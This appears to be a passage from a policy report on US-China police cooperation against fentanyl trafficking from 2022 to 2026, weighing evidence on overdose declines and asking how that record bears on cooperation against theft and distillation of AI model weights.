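In December 2025, within two months of the Busan meeting, Washington approved arms sales to Taiwan worth about $11 billion. China sanctioned American defense companies and held military exercises around Taiwan, as it had in August 2022, but this time it did not suspend police cooperation. The FBI–MPS group began in January, and Chinese officers traveled to Colorado in February.

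That is a real change from 2022, but two things may explain it. Beijing is used to arms sales, whereas visits by a Speaker are rare. The fentanyl tariff was also still in force, and Trump could have raised it if China had stopped cooperating on drugs.

Another quarrel concerned law enforcement. In the spring of 2026, Italy helped the United States take custody of Xu Zewei, whom American officials accuse of hacking universities for China. Patel said one of his trips to Italy had helped lay the groundwork for the arrest, according to Fox News' *Kash Patel*. Beijing could have retaliated by refusing to see him, but the minister of public security received him in July, and Chinese police made their 21 arrests in August.

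The war between Iran and the American and Israeli forces also strained relations. Just before Trump and Xi met on the last day of the May summit, China's Foreign Ministry said that the conflict "should never have happened" (The Standard, 2026). A week later, China restricted the three additional precursors. It had little reason to punish the DEA for a war in the Middle East, though in 2022 it had punished the agency for Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei.

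Washington may also have avoided a quarrel over Taiwan, the issue most likely to stop cooperation. Asked in May about further arms sales to the island, Trump said he had made "no commitment either way", according to WDEF's *In China summit, Trump touts “fantastic trade deals” with Xi* (2026). Fox News (2026) reported that the White House left Taiwan out of its summary of the talks, while the Chinese account put it at the center. The September summit left the dispute unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The channel may therefore have appeared durable in 2026 partly because the United States was wary of provoking Beijing.

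The most recent friction came after the tariff ended. On 5 November the State Department announced sanctions on two Chinese companies over alleged links to Cuba. China's commerce ministry objected strongly and reserved the right to respond, but Beijing extended the truce four days later. Trump and Xi had expected to meet for the third time that year at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. After the summit, by 20 November, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on the relationship.

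China had not announced a suspension in response to either measure, but it was too early to conclude that cooperation was unaffected. China could also retaliate by answering requests more slowly, and outsiders took years to see how far cooperation had declined after 2018.

The restored channel has not yet gone through a serious dispute in which China had no other incentive to keep it open. During the Taiwan dispute of December 2025, China still faced a tariff. After the tariff ended, it had summits to prepare for and a truce to preserve. An ordinary arms sale or a new round of sanctions probably won't stop counternarcotics cooperation while the presidents keep meeting, but a crisis as serious to Beijing as Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan still might.

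If the truce lapses on 10 January 2027, the first visible effect on cooperation may be a missed meeting of the drug intelligence group. The two sides take turns hosting, so the next session should be in China, and Beijing could show its displeasure just by not setting a date.

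## What the restored cooperation delivered

American and Chinese officials both call the restored cooperation a success, but they often measure it differently. Some count the substances China has placed under legal control, while others count enforcement activity, such as tips answered, arrests and convictions. Washington mainly wanted less fentanyl and fewer deaths.

Rules are the easiest result to verify because Beijing publishes each one with a date and a list of chemicals, though it can leave a rule unenforced. Operations are easier to exaggerate, because a ministry chooses which arrests to announce and can present an investigation it was already running as help for Washington. China can't fake American overdose deaths, since American coroners and medical examiners record them, but changes in the number of deaths are the hardest result to credit to Beijing because so much else affects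 them.

### Rules

China has issued many rules on drugs and their precursors. From July 2026 it controlled 412 non-medicinal narcotic and psychotropic drugs, plus all fentanyl-related substances, synthetic cannabinoids and nitazenes, according to ECNS's *Nation adds 16 substances to controlled list as it strengthens chemical oversight*. It had also restricted exports of fentanyl precursors to North America since November 2025.

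The lists still lag behind the drugs being sold, even inside China. In 2025 Chinese authorities seized 9.3 tons of unlisted addictive substances, excluding nitrous oxide, a more than 17-fold increase in a year. Precursor lists lag in the same way.

### Joint cases and response times

Chinese police took a little over three months to act on the American tip of early May 2026 that led to 21 arrests. That is fairly quick, but Xinhua reports that the two names the Americans supplied were already part of an open Chinese case, and that police merged the investigations. Two Americans had allegedly bought chemicals to make synthetic cannabinoids, not fentanyl, and the drugs ended up with inmates in several federal and state prisons.

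The case is still encouraging in one respect, because Chinese police made arrests even though the chemicals were not controlled in China, a point 玉渊谭天 emphasizes. Beijing had sometimes turned down American requests because the conduct broke no Chinese law. However, Xinhua names no charge, so it is unclear what offense the suspects allegedly committed.

Chinese police acted faster against the supplier whom American officials raised at the drug intelligence meeting in February 2026. They arrested him in April, seven to eleven weeks later.

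The Wuhan case took much longer. On 14 August 2026 a court there sentenced a man surnamed Xia to six years in prison and his son to five and a half. They had organized the illegal sale of 123 batches of controlled stimulants for more than 1.69 million yuan (roughly $240,000), according to Xinhua. The DEA had notified the MPS of the case in 2023, so the sentences came about two and a half to three and a half years later. The joint fentanyl case that began with a Homeland Security tip in 2017 reached sentencing in two to three years. The restored channel doesn't look any faster at producing convictions, though the speed depends on Chinese courts as well as police.

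Xinhua dates the DEA's notice only to 2023, so it is unclear whether the DEA sent it during the suspension. The suspension covered 319 of that year's 365 days, which makes a date within it more likely. But casework had nearly stopped during those months, and in December, after the suspension ended, the Foreign Ministry said China had responded to an American request to verify leads. If the notice did arrive during the suspension, the MPS kept at least one American lead and eventually acted on it, which would make the channel a little more robust than it looked at the time.

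In 2024 the two countries also worked together on money laundering. That June, the US Justice Department announced charges in Los Angeles against Sinaloa Cartel associates and Chinese underground bankers accused of laundering more than $50 million in drug money. Chinese police had arrested a suspect who fled after prosecutors first brought charges in 2023. Because the United States and China have no extradition treaty, an American court was unlikely to try him.

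| Case | American information | Chinese action | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money laundering, Los Angeles | First charges in 2023 | Arrest announced June 2024 | About 6 to 18 months from the charges |
| Stimulant substances, Wuhan | DEA notice in 2023 | Sentences 14 August 2026 | 31 to 43 months |
| Suspect surnamed Gong, Tianjin | Undated | Arrest February 2026 | Unknown |
| Opioid supplier | Meeting of 10–12 February 2026 | Arrest April 2026 | 7 to 11 weeks |
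| Cannabinoid precursors, Hebei | Early May 2026 | 21 arrests mid-August 2026 | About 14 weeks |

These intervals probably flatter the channel, because a tip that Chinese police ignored would not appear in the table at all.

Very few joint cases are publicly known. By late September, 玉渊谭天 had counted three joint drug investigations made public in 2026, plus the return of one drug fugitive. By comparison, Chinese police solved about 27,000 drug cases of all kinds in 2025 and seized 550.6 metric tons of precursor chemicals, according to ECNS. There must be other joint cases that haven't been made public, but even ten times as many would be too few to stop the trade by removing sellers from it.

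They could still matter by frightening other sellers. The DEA's annual drug assessment noted that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling to international customers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026). If cooperation reduced the fentanyl supply, it probably did so mainly by making sellers more cautious.

### American deaths since 2023

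US overdose deaths from all drugs fell 24.4%, from 105,007 in 2023 to 79,384 in 2024, according to *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026), published in the weekly report of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

Later counts are provisional. CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) estimates 69,973 overdose deaths for 2025. Of these, 44,564 involved opioids, down from 55,296 opioid deaths a year earlier. In August, CDC (2026) put the total for the twelve months to March 2026 at 67,798, down 12.3% on the previous year. Reported deaths still rose in 430 counties over the same period, according to Jennings (2026) in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*.

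The decline in US overdose deaths began too early for the Woodside agreement to have caused it. The twelve-month total peaked at 112,418 in August 2023, three months before the summit (Dasgupta 2026, *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*). A twelve-month total starts falling only when deaths in the latest month drop below those in the same month a year earlier, so monthly deaths had probably started falling before August. The death rate had peaked by mid-2023 in 45 states, including eight where it peaked in 2020.

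But overdose deaths fell fastest from early 2024 to spring 2025, according to Nabarun Dasgupta, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina quoted in WGCU's *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims* (2026). That was just after China restored cooperation. China's help can't explain why deaths started to fall, but it might partly explain why they fell so fast.

### The evidence for a supply shock

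Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues make the main argument for China's influence in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (*Science*, January 2026). They suggest that a major disruption, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions", hit the fentanyl trade in mid- or late 2023 and sharply reduced deaths in both the United States and Canada.

Dealers who run short of a drug often dilute it rather than raise the price, so falling purity can indicate a shortage. *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the fentanyl powder police seized averaged roughly 25% purity at its peak in 2023 and about 11% by the end of 2024. The number of fentanyl seizures also fell by 37% between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. That drop seems unlikely to reflect less police effort, given the political attention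 to fentanyl.

The researchers also searched Reddit for posts by drug users about a fentanyl "drought" and checked by hand that the posts were about fentanyl. Complaints jumped in July 2023. Moderators then temporarily banned the subject, and complaints surged again when they lifted the ban in mid-2024.

None of this evidence points to China in particular, so the researchers turned to Canada, where traffickers mostly make fentanyl themselves from imported precursors instead of buying the finished drug from Mexico. If Mexican police or a war between cartels had caused the shortage, Canada should have escaped most of it. But Canadian opioid deaths, hospital admissions and ambulance calls also began to fall in the third quarter of 2023. Since producers in Mexico and Canada both depend on Chinese chemicals, the researchers concluded that the shortage most plausibly began in China.

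This argument is sensible, but it relies on ruling out other explanations. The researchers have no direct record of Chinese enforcement in mid-2023, and most of the Chinese measures they cite came after Woodside. Keith Humphreys, a co-author and former White House drug policy adviser, suggests China may have begun its crackdown months before announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution told The Philadelphia Inquirer that she doubted this, because relations were tense that summer and Beijing would have wanted to publicize any enforcement.

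Her objection is persuasive but not conclusive. China did quietly resume reporting suspicious shipments before the summit, but only by a couple of weeks, and Humphreys's argument requires China to have acted by about June.

Descriptions of the study often overstate its certainty. In *Study* (Driscoll, 2026), the University of Maryland, where two of the researchers work, says Chinese restrictions on precursors "most likely" caused the shortage. Peter Reuter, one of those two, said in The Baltimore Sun's *Fentanyl pipeline snapped* that the team was "reasonably sure" something had happened to the precursor supply from China. That leaves open whether the Chinese government was responsible. A supplier might also have quit because American prosecutors had indicted a competitor.

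### Objections to the purity data

Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues tested the theory by region in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (September 2026). They reasoned that if stronger fentanyl kills more people, deaths should have risen when purity rose and fallen when it fell.

In the DEA's national data, the purity of fentanyl powder doubled from 12.8% in July 2022 to 25.8% in September 2023. Even though purity rose, the monthly rate of fentanyl deaths fell over that period by 45% in the Midwest, 20% in the Northeast and 15% in the South. It rose only in the West, by 9%. After that, purity dropped by more than half, and deaths fell by 44% to 49% in every region.

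Two series that both decline for a year will look related even if they are unrelated. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore compared month-to-month changes after removing each series' general trend. During the decline, lower purity still went with fewer deaths in the Northeast and Midwest, but the link in the South and West was too weak to distinguish from chance.

As a check, they also correlated overdose deaths with consumer confidence, which has no direct effect on whether a dose of fentanyl kills someone. Before they removed the trends, the correlation was −0.73, much stronger than the 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues had reported for purity. The purity correlation could therefore just reflect purity and deaths both changing as the pandemic receded.

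The DEA's data may be a worse problem, because some of the apparent rise and fall in purity may come from a change in which samples its chemists tested. In 2023 and 2024 the agency told its laboratories to concentrate on seizures above 800 grams, which tend to be purer than what users buy.

That weakness also limits the critique. If the DEA's figures are a poor guide to street fentanyl, then their failure to track deaths in 2022 and 2023 says little about whether real purity mattered. The regional tests also covered only 15 and 12 months, too few to detect a modest effect. Dasgupta and colleagues have seriously weakened the purity evidence without showing that there was no shortage, and the Canadian parallel and the Reddit complaints don't depend on DEA samples. (They did find that opioid deaths in Toronto peaked around the start of 2021 while purity there stayed high into early 2024, which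 makes Canada look less uniform too.)

Dahlen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*, compared states using a different measure, the share of drug seizures that contained fentanyl. Nationally, that share fell from 28.8% to 23.2% as deaths halved. They estimate that this change accounts for about 340 fewer deaths a month, or 9% of the decline. China's contribution could be larger than 9%, because their data count a bag of weak fentanyl the same as a strong one.

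More recent data from the western United States weaken the case that China caused a lasting fentanyl shortage. Tanz and colleagues report one laboratory's measurements of fentanyl in the urine of patients in addiction treatment. Between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, levels fell by 38% in the Northeast, 34% in the Midwest and 65% in the South. In the West, they fell by 59% until the third quarter of 2024 and then rose by 268%, to about 50% above their early 2023 level.

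The western rebound happened while China was adding precursor controls and its police were working with the DEA and FBI. It happened partly because western users have moved from counterfeit pills to powder, which is generally stronger. Still, traffickers evidently had enough fentanyl to supply the powder.

### Other reasons deaths may have fallen

Felbab-Brown credits the Biden administration with important efforts against Mexican cartels, but she told WGCU that she could not name one cartel that had been dismantled. Traffickers can usually replace a lost shipment, as Jonathan Caulkins, who co-wrote the *Science* study, explained to Inter-American Dialogue (2026). Mexican enforcement also does not easily explain the fall in Canada, for the reason Vangelov and colleagues gave.

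Treatment and naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, became more widely available over these years and almost certainly saved lives. They probably don't explain such a sudden national drop in overdose deaths by themselves, since medication for opioid addiction reaches only about a quarter of the people who could benefit (Dowell, Nataraj and colleagues, 2025, *Why have overdose deaths decreased?*).

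Dowell and colleagues at the CDC stress that fewer people are at risk. Doctors prescribe fewer opioids than they used to, so fewer patients become addicted, and many of the people in most danger have already died. They estimate that about 110,000 more people would have died by 2023 if the number of people misusing opioids had stayed at its 2016 level.

They add an explanation for the timing, which they call saturation. Deaths rose steeply while fentanyl was replacing heroin, because people accustomed to a weaker drug were getting a much stronger one. Once fentanyl had taken over a local market, few users were left to switch. With the number of users also shrinking, deaths could then decline even if the fentanyl supply didn't change. Saturation fits the geography well, because fentanyl spread from east to west and eastern states generally improved first. China's actions should have affected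 the whole country at roughly the same time. Saturation is less able to explain why users complained of a drought.

How long any shortage lasts depends more on sellers' ability to adapt. Producers can switch to unlisted chemicals or buy from other countries such as India, a risk the *Science* paper acknowledges, according to Petrova. Earlier disruptions faded. After China controlled carfentanil, a stronger relative of fentanyl, in 2017, American overdose deaths dipped in 2018 but were climbing again by 2019, according to Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction*. The present decline has lasted much longer, and longer than experts expected, according to Driscoll. That could mean China's controls are unusually effective, or that much of the decline never depended on them.

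Most likely, deaths had begun falling for domestic reasons, and a shortage of precursors then helped speed the decline in 2024. Chinese enforcement probably contributed to that shortage. Even Dasgupta and Felbab-Brown, who reject a simple supply explanation, include the deal with China among the policies that helped, according to WGCU. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much the deal contributed.

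### The dispute over Chinese compliance

Some American critics think Beijing was encouraging the drug trade. In April 2024 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that China was refunding value-added tax to companies that exported fentanyl materials and other synthetic drugs, including substances illegal in China. In his 2025 tariff order, Trump also accused China of subsidizing these exports.

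The finding is embarrassing for Beijing but doesn't prove intent. Countries with a value-added tax commonly refund it on exports, and officials may have drawn up the refund list without checking it against the drug schedules. A smuggler who mislabels her parcels is also unlikely to claim a refund under the drug's real name. The committee's case would be much stronger if exporters had collected refunds on shipments that reached traffickers.

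Beijing denies encouraging the trade and cites its enforcement. The Chinese embassy told the Inquirer that between October 2023 and August 2025, authorities shut down 286 companies, made more than 500 others delete information about chemical sales, and removed about 160,000 advertisements.

Chinese sellers told the Inquirer that oversight of listed substances and online advertising had become closer, but that enforcement varied widely from place to place. An employee of a chemical manufacturer in Hubei, the province where Wuhan is, said some companies had left the business after 2023. The employee said their own company still sold controlled chemicals to customers including some in Mexico, though not many, and that it was "not much trouble to do that".

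The remark comes from one anonymous employee, so it can't be generalized to the whole industry. It is compatible with the embassy's figures, though, because police can close hundreds of firms and determined buyers can still find a supplier. It also suggests that some of the decline in sales came from companies choosing to leave a riskier business, and they could return if enforcement relaxed.

### What could be verified from outside China

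Joint cases are easier to check when part of the case is in the United States. The cannabinoid case has defendants there, and American police arrested a suspect from Georgia in the Tianjin case, so court filings may eventually show when investigators sent their information and what they got back. The Wuhan case is harder for outsiders to check because Xinhua published a surname, a sum of money and a year, which would not let a foreign researcher establish what the DEA's notice contributed.

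The closure of the 286 companies is even harder to check, because the embassy published a total without names. If Beijing gave Washington the names, the DEA could watch for the same owners selling under new company names. Researchers can count the advertisements that remain online without China's help, but they would miss sellers who have moved to private messages.

The most direct test of Chinese enforcement would be for American agents to pose as Mexican buyers and order a controlled precursor from a sample of Chinese sellers every year. A fall in the share of sellers willing to ship would be better evidence of enforcement than the number of arrests. In 2023 Beijing warned its chemical firms about entrapment by foreign police, so it is unlikely to welcome such a test.

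## How far the drug record applies to the theft of AI models

Chinese police have never publicly handled an American request about stolen model weights, so the drug record is the nearest evidence of what they would do. Anyone who reasons from one to the other relies on three premises:

1. Beijing halts police cooperation over unrelated disputes.
2. A channel against model theft would depend on the same ministries and the same political consent as the drug channel.
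3. Beijing would have no stronger interest in keeping that channel open than it had with fentanyl.

If all three are true, China could suspend a channel against model theft as it suspended the drug channel, and Washington would probably have to make concessions to China to start or restore it.

### Whether the premises hold

The evidence that Beijing halts police cooperation over unrelated disputes comes mostly from one event, the suspension of August 2022. In 2025 and 2026 Chinese police kept working with the Americans through a large arms sale to Taiwan and several other disputes, including one about AI. On 23 July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" if Chinese firms copied American models in ways that amounted to intellectual property theft, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The next day,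 the minister of public security received FBI Director Kash Patel in Beijing. Beijing could still suspend a new channel over an unrelated dispute, as it suspended cooperation in 2022, but that precedent doesn't make suspension likely in any given year.

The premise about ministries and consent is stronger. The MPS would investigate a server in China, and a request for evidence usable in an American court would go to the Ministry of Justice under the 2000 agreement. According to Reuters, the MPS said in July that its recent work with the Americans followed a consensus between Trump and Xi. If police need that consensus to answer a request about drugs, they would also need it to answer one about model weights, and a single decision by the leadership could stop both.

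Model theft would also involve ministries that have little to do with drugs. In Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials complained about the copying of American models to Chinese regulators, not police. Chinese developers have taken questions about copying to the industry ministry, The Straits Times reports. Each additional ministry can object, especially if its job is to promote Chinese AI. Beijing might prefer to handle the subject in a separate dialogue on AI, although the diplomats in it couldn't seize servers. That dialogue could stop or resume separately from police cooperation, as the climate talks did when they restarted four months before the drug talks.

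The comparison between drugs and AI models is weakest on Beijing's own interest in cooperating. Fentanyl has killed far more people in America than in China, but criminals could use a stolen AI model against Chinese banks as easily as American ones.

Even if Beijing cared more about model theft, the events of 2022 suggest that it might still suspend the channel. China halted legal assistance and canceled military talks even though both served its own interests. Those interests had more effect on how the contacts resumed, since only drug cooperation required a visible American concession. If China had a stronger interest in preventing model theft, Washington would probably have to concede less for a channel against it.

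### Who takes the model

China's interest depends heavily on who the thief is.

If a criminal gang hacks into an American laboratory and copies its model weights, that conduct is also a crime in China. Article 285 of China's Criminal Law covers breaking into computer systems to obtain data, and article 219 covers serious theft of trade secrets. Beijing could not easily reply, as it has in drug cases, that the conduct was legal. It might question its jurisdiction if both the thieves and the victim were foreign, but a server in China would give its police something to investigate.

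Chinese police already work with the FBI against online criminals when Chinese citizens are among the likely victims. In 2026 they worked with American and Emirati police against fraud operations in Dubai, and the three forces caught 276 suspects, according to Xinhua's *China-U.S. law enforcement cooperation yields tangible results* (2026). If a gang used a stolen model to run telephone scams in Mandarin, the MPS would want to catch the gang even without an American request. Beijing should be at least as worried about terrorists with a capable model.

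Theft by an insider is a harder case. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking trade secrets about the company's AI hardware while secretly working with two companies in China. They could arrest him because he was in California. If he had reached China first, they would have needed Beijing to act against a man whose knowledge a Chinese company wanted, and Chinese law does not allow the extradition of Chinese citizens. Chinese prosecutors could still try such a person in China, but they would probably be more willing to if he were offering model weights to the highest bidder than if he had become chief scientist at a laboratory Beijing admires.

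If Chinese state hackers took the weights, a police channel would be useless, because Washington would be asking the government behind the theft for help. However, the two governments seem able to keep state hacking separate from ordinary police work. In late August 2026, the FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force published *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a warning about a group they linked to China. Earlier that month, a joint drug case had led to 21 arrests in China.

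American investigators may not know at first whether they are dealing with ordinary criminals or thieves working for the Chinese state. If they tell the MPS how they traced a gang, and the gang turns out to work for a Chinese intelligence agency, they will have shown that agency how to hide better next time. Fear of this would make the FBI share less, leaving Chinese police with less evidence even in ordinary criminal cases.

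### The accusations over distillation

Most public American accusations against Chinese AI firms concern unauthorized distillation, in which the weights never leave the owner's servers. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate its answers. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's abilities, and the developer saves much of the cost of building them.

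OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after DeepSeek's cheap R1 model had surprised the industry, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like ordinary customers. The same month, OpenAI told members of the House China committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distill American models by "new, obfuscated methods", Defense One (2026) reports. Google described a smaller campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

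The US government took up the complaint in April. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told federal agencies in a memo that actors, most of them based in China, were using proxy accounts to extract the abilities of American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called this "pure slander". Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says that a day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments and sent Beijing a formal message.

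The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, when the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu). The agencies alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. MiniMax reportedly redirected its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

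The agencies also wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this was an inference and that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state had directed the work.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day. Its spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and claimed that American companies' own reports show them distilling Chinese models extensively. The spokesperson also promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, according to the translation in The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*. *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026),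 an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, quotes the Foreign Ministry attributing China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance".

Anthropic and OpenAI made further accusations in September, both involving Moonshot. Moonshot had previously told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture, and denied that distillation was responsible, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). (VOA uses "SI", for superintelligence, to mean AI.)

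Many Chinese developers have said in print that they train models on the output of American models, which is good independent evidence of the practice. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, according to The Straits Times. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for a version of Alibaba's Qwen. They probably didn't consider this theft, since they published their method. Papers like this don't show that anyone used fraudulent accounts, though. The public evidence for that comes mainly from the American companies and agencies.

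It is also unclear how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Just Security, which favors sanctions on the companies, concedes that the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any one of them.

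### What Chinese police could pursue

Distillation itself is not illegal, and a customer who breaks a company's terms of use has normally broken a contract, which is not a police matter. Chinese police might have a crime to investigate if a company distilling a model opened accounts with stolen identities or payment cards, or broke into a system to get answers its owner had blocked. Even then, they would be investigating some of China's best-known technology firms on behalf of American competitors.

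At the Chengdu talks, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitment, according to The Straits Times.

An American request about distillation would therefore resemble a request about an unscheduled precursor. Both the chemical and the technique have many lawful uses, so Chinese police have little to enforce until their government says which uses are illegal. Chinese developers have asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organized collection of training data begins. If the ministry answers with a binding rule, that rule will do roughly what scheduling does for a chemical. A request about stolen weights is more like a request about finished fentanyl, which China has banned as a class since 2019.

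The dispute over distillation could also harm cooperation against the theft of weights. A channel against model theft would be open to retaliation over AI, where the two governments are already threatening each other, as well as over unrelated disputes such as Taiwan.

### Fentanyl and stolen weights compared

| | Fentanyl | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks for help | Mostly the United States | Mostly the United States, but China too if thieves take a Chinese company's private model |
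| Who suffers | Mostly Americans | The developer at once, then anyone the thieves attack, including people in China |
| How fast harm spreads | Over weeks or months, one shipment at a time | Within hours, by copying |
| Whether outsiders can verify China's help | Partly, through published rules, arrests and tests of seized drugs | Partly, through arrests and servers going offline, but nobody can prove that every copy is gone |
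| Whether the state may favor the suspect | Seldom, since many are small traders | Seldom for a criminal gang, often for a leading AI company |

Of the differences between drug cases and model theft, speed most weakens the case for a police channel. A model made up of a trillion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a thief could copy over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. The fastest known Chinese arrest after an American drug tip took at least seven weeks, long enough to copy the model more than 260 times.

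When police seize a kilogram of fentanyl, nobody can use it, but seizing a server recovers stolen model weights only if the thieves kept no other copy. Chinese help would therefore be most valuable in the first day after a theft. After that, police could still arrest the thieves and find out who had bought copies. They might also stop the gang from running the model on machines in China, because a large model needs many expensive chips in a place that police can find.

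Speed also affects the bargaining. Washington spent months in 2023 weighing whether to delist the institute. After a serious theft it would have hours, and it would be asking for something only China could do. Beijing would be in a very strong position to demand concessions, though it would look very bad if it held out for them while terrorists copied a dangerous model.

Outside a crisis, U.S. officials may feel less pressure to make concessions to China for help with model theft than with fentanyl. Overdoses still kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and senators hear about those deaths from their constituents. Model theft has caused no comparable harm so far, and its first victim is a wealthy company.

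Verification is poor in both fields. American technicians could see from abroad that a server had stopped responding, much as they can see that a chemical seller's website has gone offline. A copy of the server's disk and logs from Chinese police would show when the weights arrived and whether anyone had sent them elsewhere. But the police could first delete any entries they wanted to hide, and the FBI would have trouble noticing.

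The biggest difference for the police may be the suspect's standing. The man sentenced by a Wuhan court in August 2026, after a DEA tip, had organized sales worth about $240,000, and no ministry had a reason to protect him. AI companies have much better connections. The Straits Times reports that in January 2026 eight Chinese agencies published a manufacturing policy that includes support for distillation. The agencies did not tell companies to distill American models, but a police officer in Hangzhou would still want clear permission from above before raiding a company that was doing what national policy encourages.

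### China's own models

China has more to lose from model theft than it did a few years ago. ByteDance has kept the weights of its main Doubao models private, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen3-Max in 2025. If an employee copied one of these models to a server in Virginia, the MPS would need the FBI's help. That possibility would give Beijing a practical reason to keep a channel open, a reason it largely lacked with fentanyl. Washington still has a stronger reason, because the best American models are more capable and so more tempting to thieves.

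Chinese companies also publish the weights of many capable models, and the Commerce Ministry presented this in September as evidence of China's openness. Nobody has to steal a published model, so a channel against theft offers these companies little protection. A Chinese official could ask why a stolen American model is an emergency when criminals can already download a Chinese one for free.

The official would have a point if the two models were about equally capable. But if the stolen one were much better at, for example, breaking into computer networks, criminals would gain an ability they could not have downloaded. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap in capability to widen in the near term as China loses access to computing power. A wider gap would make a stolen American model more dangerous in a gang's hands and more useful to a Chinese laboratory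 that had fallen behind.

Beijing would thus probably care more about model theft by criminals and terrorists than it did about fentanyl. It seems unlikely to care more about distillation or theft by the state's own hackers, and may want American requests in those cases to fail. Its interest in stopping theft by insiders would fall somewhere in between, depending on their new employer.

### The same theft in 2022 and 2026

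If a criminal group copied the weights of an American model and the FBI traced them to a rented server in Hangzhou, the FBI would want Chinese police to take the server offline, preserve its logs and find out who rented it.

If the FBI makes its request on 1 October 2022, eight weeks after the suspension, it probably gets nothing. The Justice Department can send a translated request to China's Ministry of Justice, and an FBI officer in Beijing can call the MPS, but Beijing has announced that it is halting both legal assistance and cooperation against transnational crime. The ambassador might raise the matter with a minister. The quickest remedy could well be for the laboratory to write to the hosting company, which might shut down the server for breaking its rules.

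Beijing might have made an exception for an obvious danger, but in October 2022 ChatGPT had not yet been released, and few police officers anywhere would have seen a stolen language model as more than a commercial loss.

The evidence might not have lasted until relations improved. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep their logs for six months, so the hosting company could have deleted them in April 2023. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside that November, 410 days after the request, to resume cooperation, and their agreement mentioned only drugs.

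Now suppose the FBI sends the same request on 1 September 2026. Patel met the minister of public security less than six weeks earlier, and Xi is due in Washington later in the month, so the MPS has a good reason to look helpful. None of the FBI's four working groups with the ministry covers hacking or trade secrets, but officers in the online fraud group know each other and could pass the request on.

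If Chinese police worked as fast as they did in that year's two best-documented drug cases, they would make an arrest between 20 October and 8 December. The logs should still exist then, because the hosting company has to keep them until March. But by then the thieves would have had at least seven weeks to copy the weights elsewhere.

The request would also be pending during a tense autumn between the two governments. One week after sending it, the FBI signs the advisory against six Chinese AI companies, and the next day China's Commerce Ministry threatens countermeasures. In mid-November the United States tightens its controls on AI chips. The real drug channel got through the same weeks without an announced suspension, so a request about a criminal gang might have too. An MPS officer would still have reason to check with his superiors before helping the FBI protect an American AI company,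 and each check would take time.

Drug cases are an imperfect guide to the timing. Police may let a drug investigation run for weeks to catch the buyers, but they can disconnect a server in an afternoon if they want to. Seven weeks therefore seems too pessimistic. However, Chinese police might ignore the tip.

A conviction would take much longer. The sentences in the Wuhan drug case came 31 to 43 months after the DEA's notice, and at that pace a court would sentence the Hangzhou suspects between April 2029 and April 2030. If American prosecutors wanted the logs for their own trial, they would have to find out whether China had resumed formal legal assistance. Neither government has announced that it has.

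The improvement from 2022 to 2026 depends on the thief being an ordinary criminal. If the person renting the Hangzhou server turned out to work for a leading Chinese laboratory, the FBI might get little more help in 2026 than in 2022.

### What Beijing might ask for

Beijing has not publicly named a price for help against model theft, so any list of its demands is conjecture.

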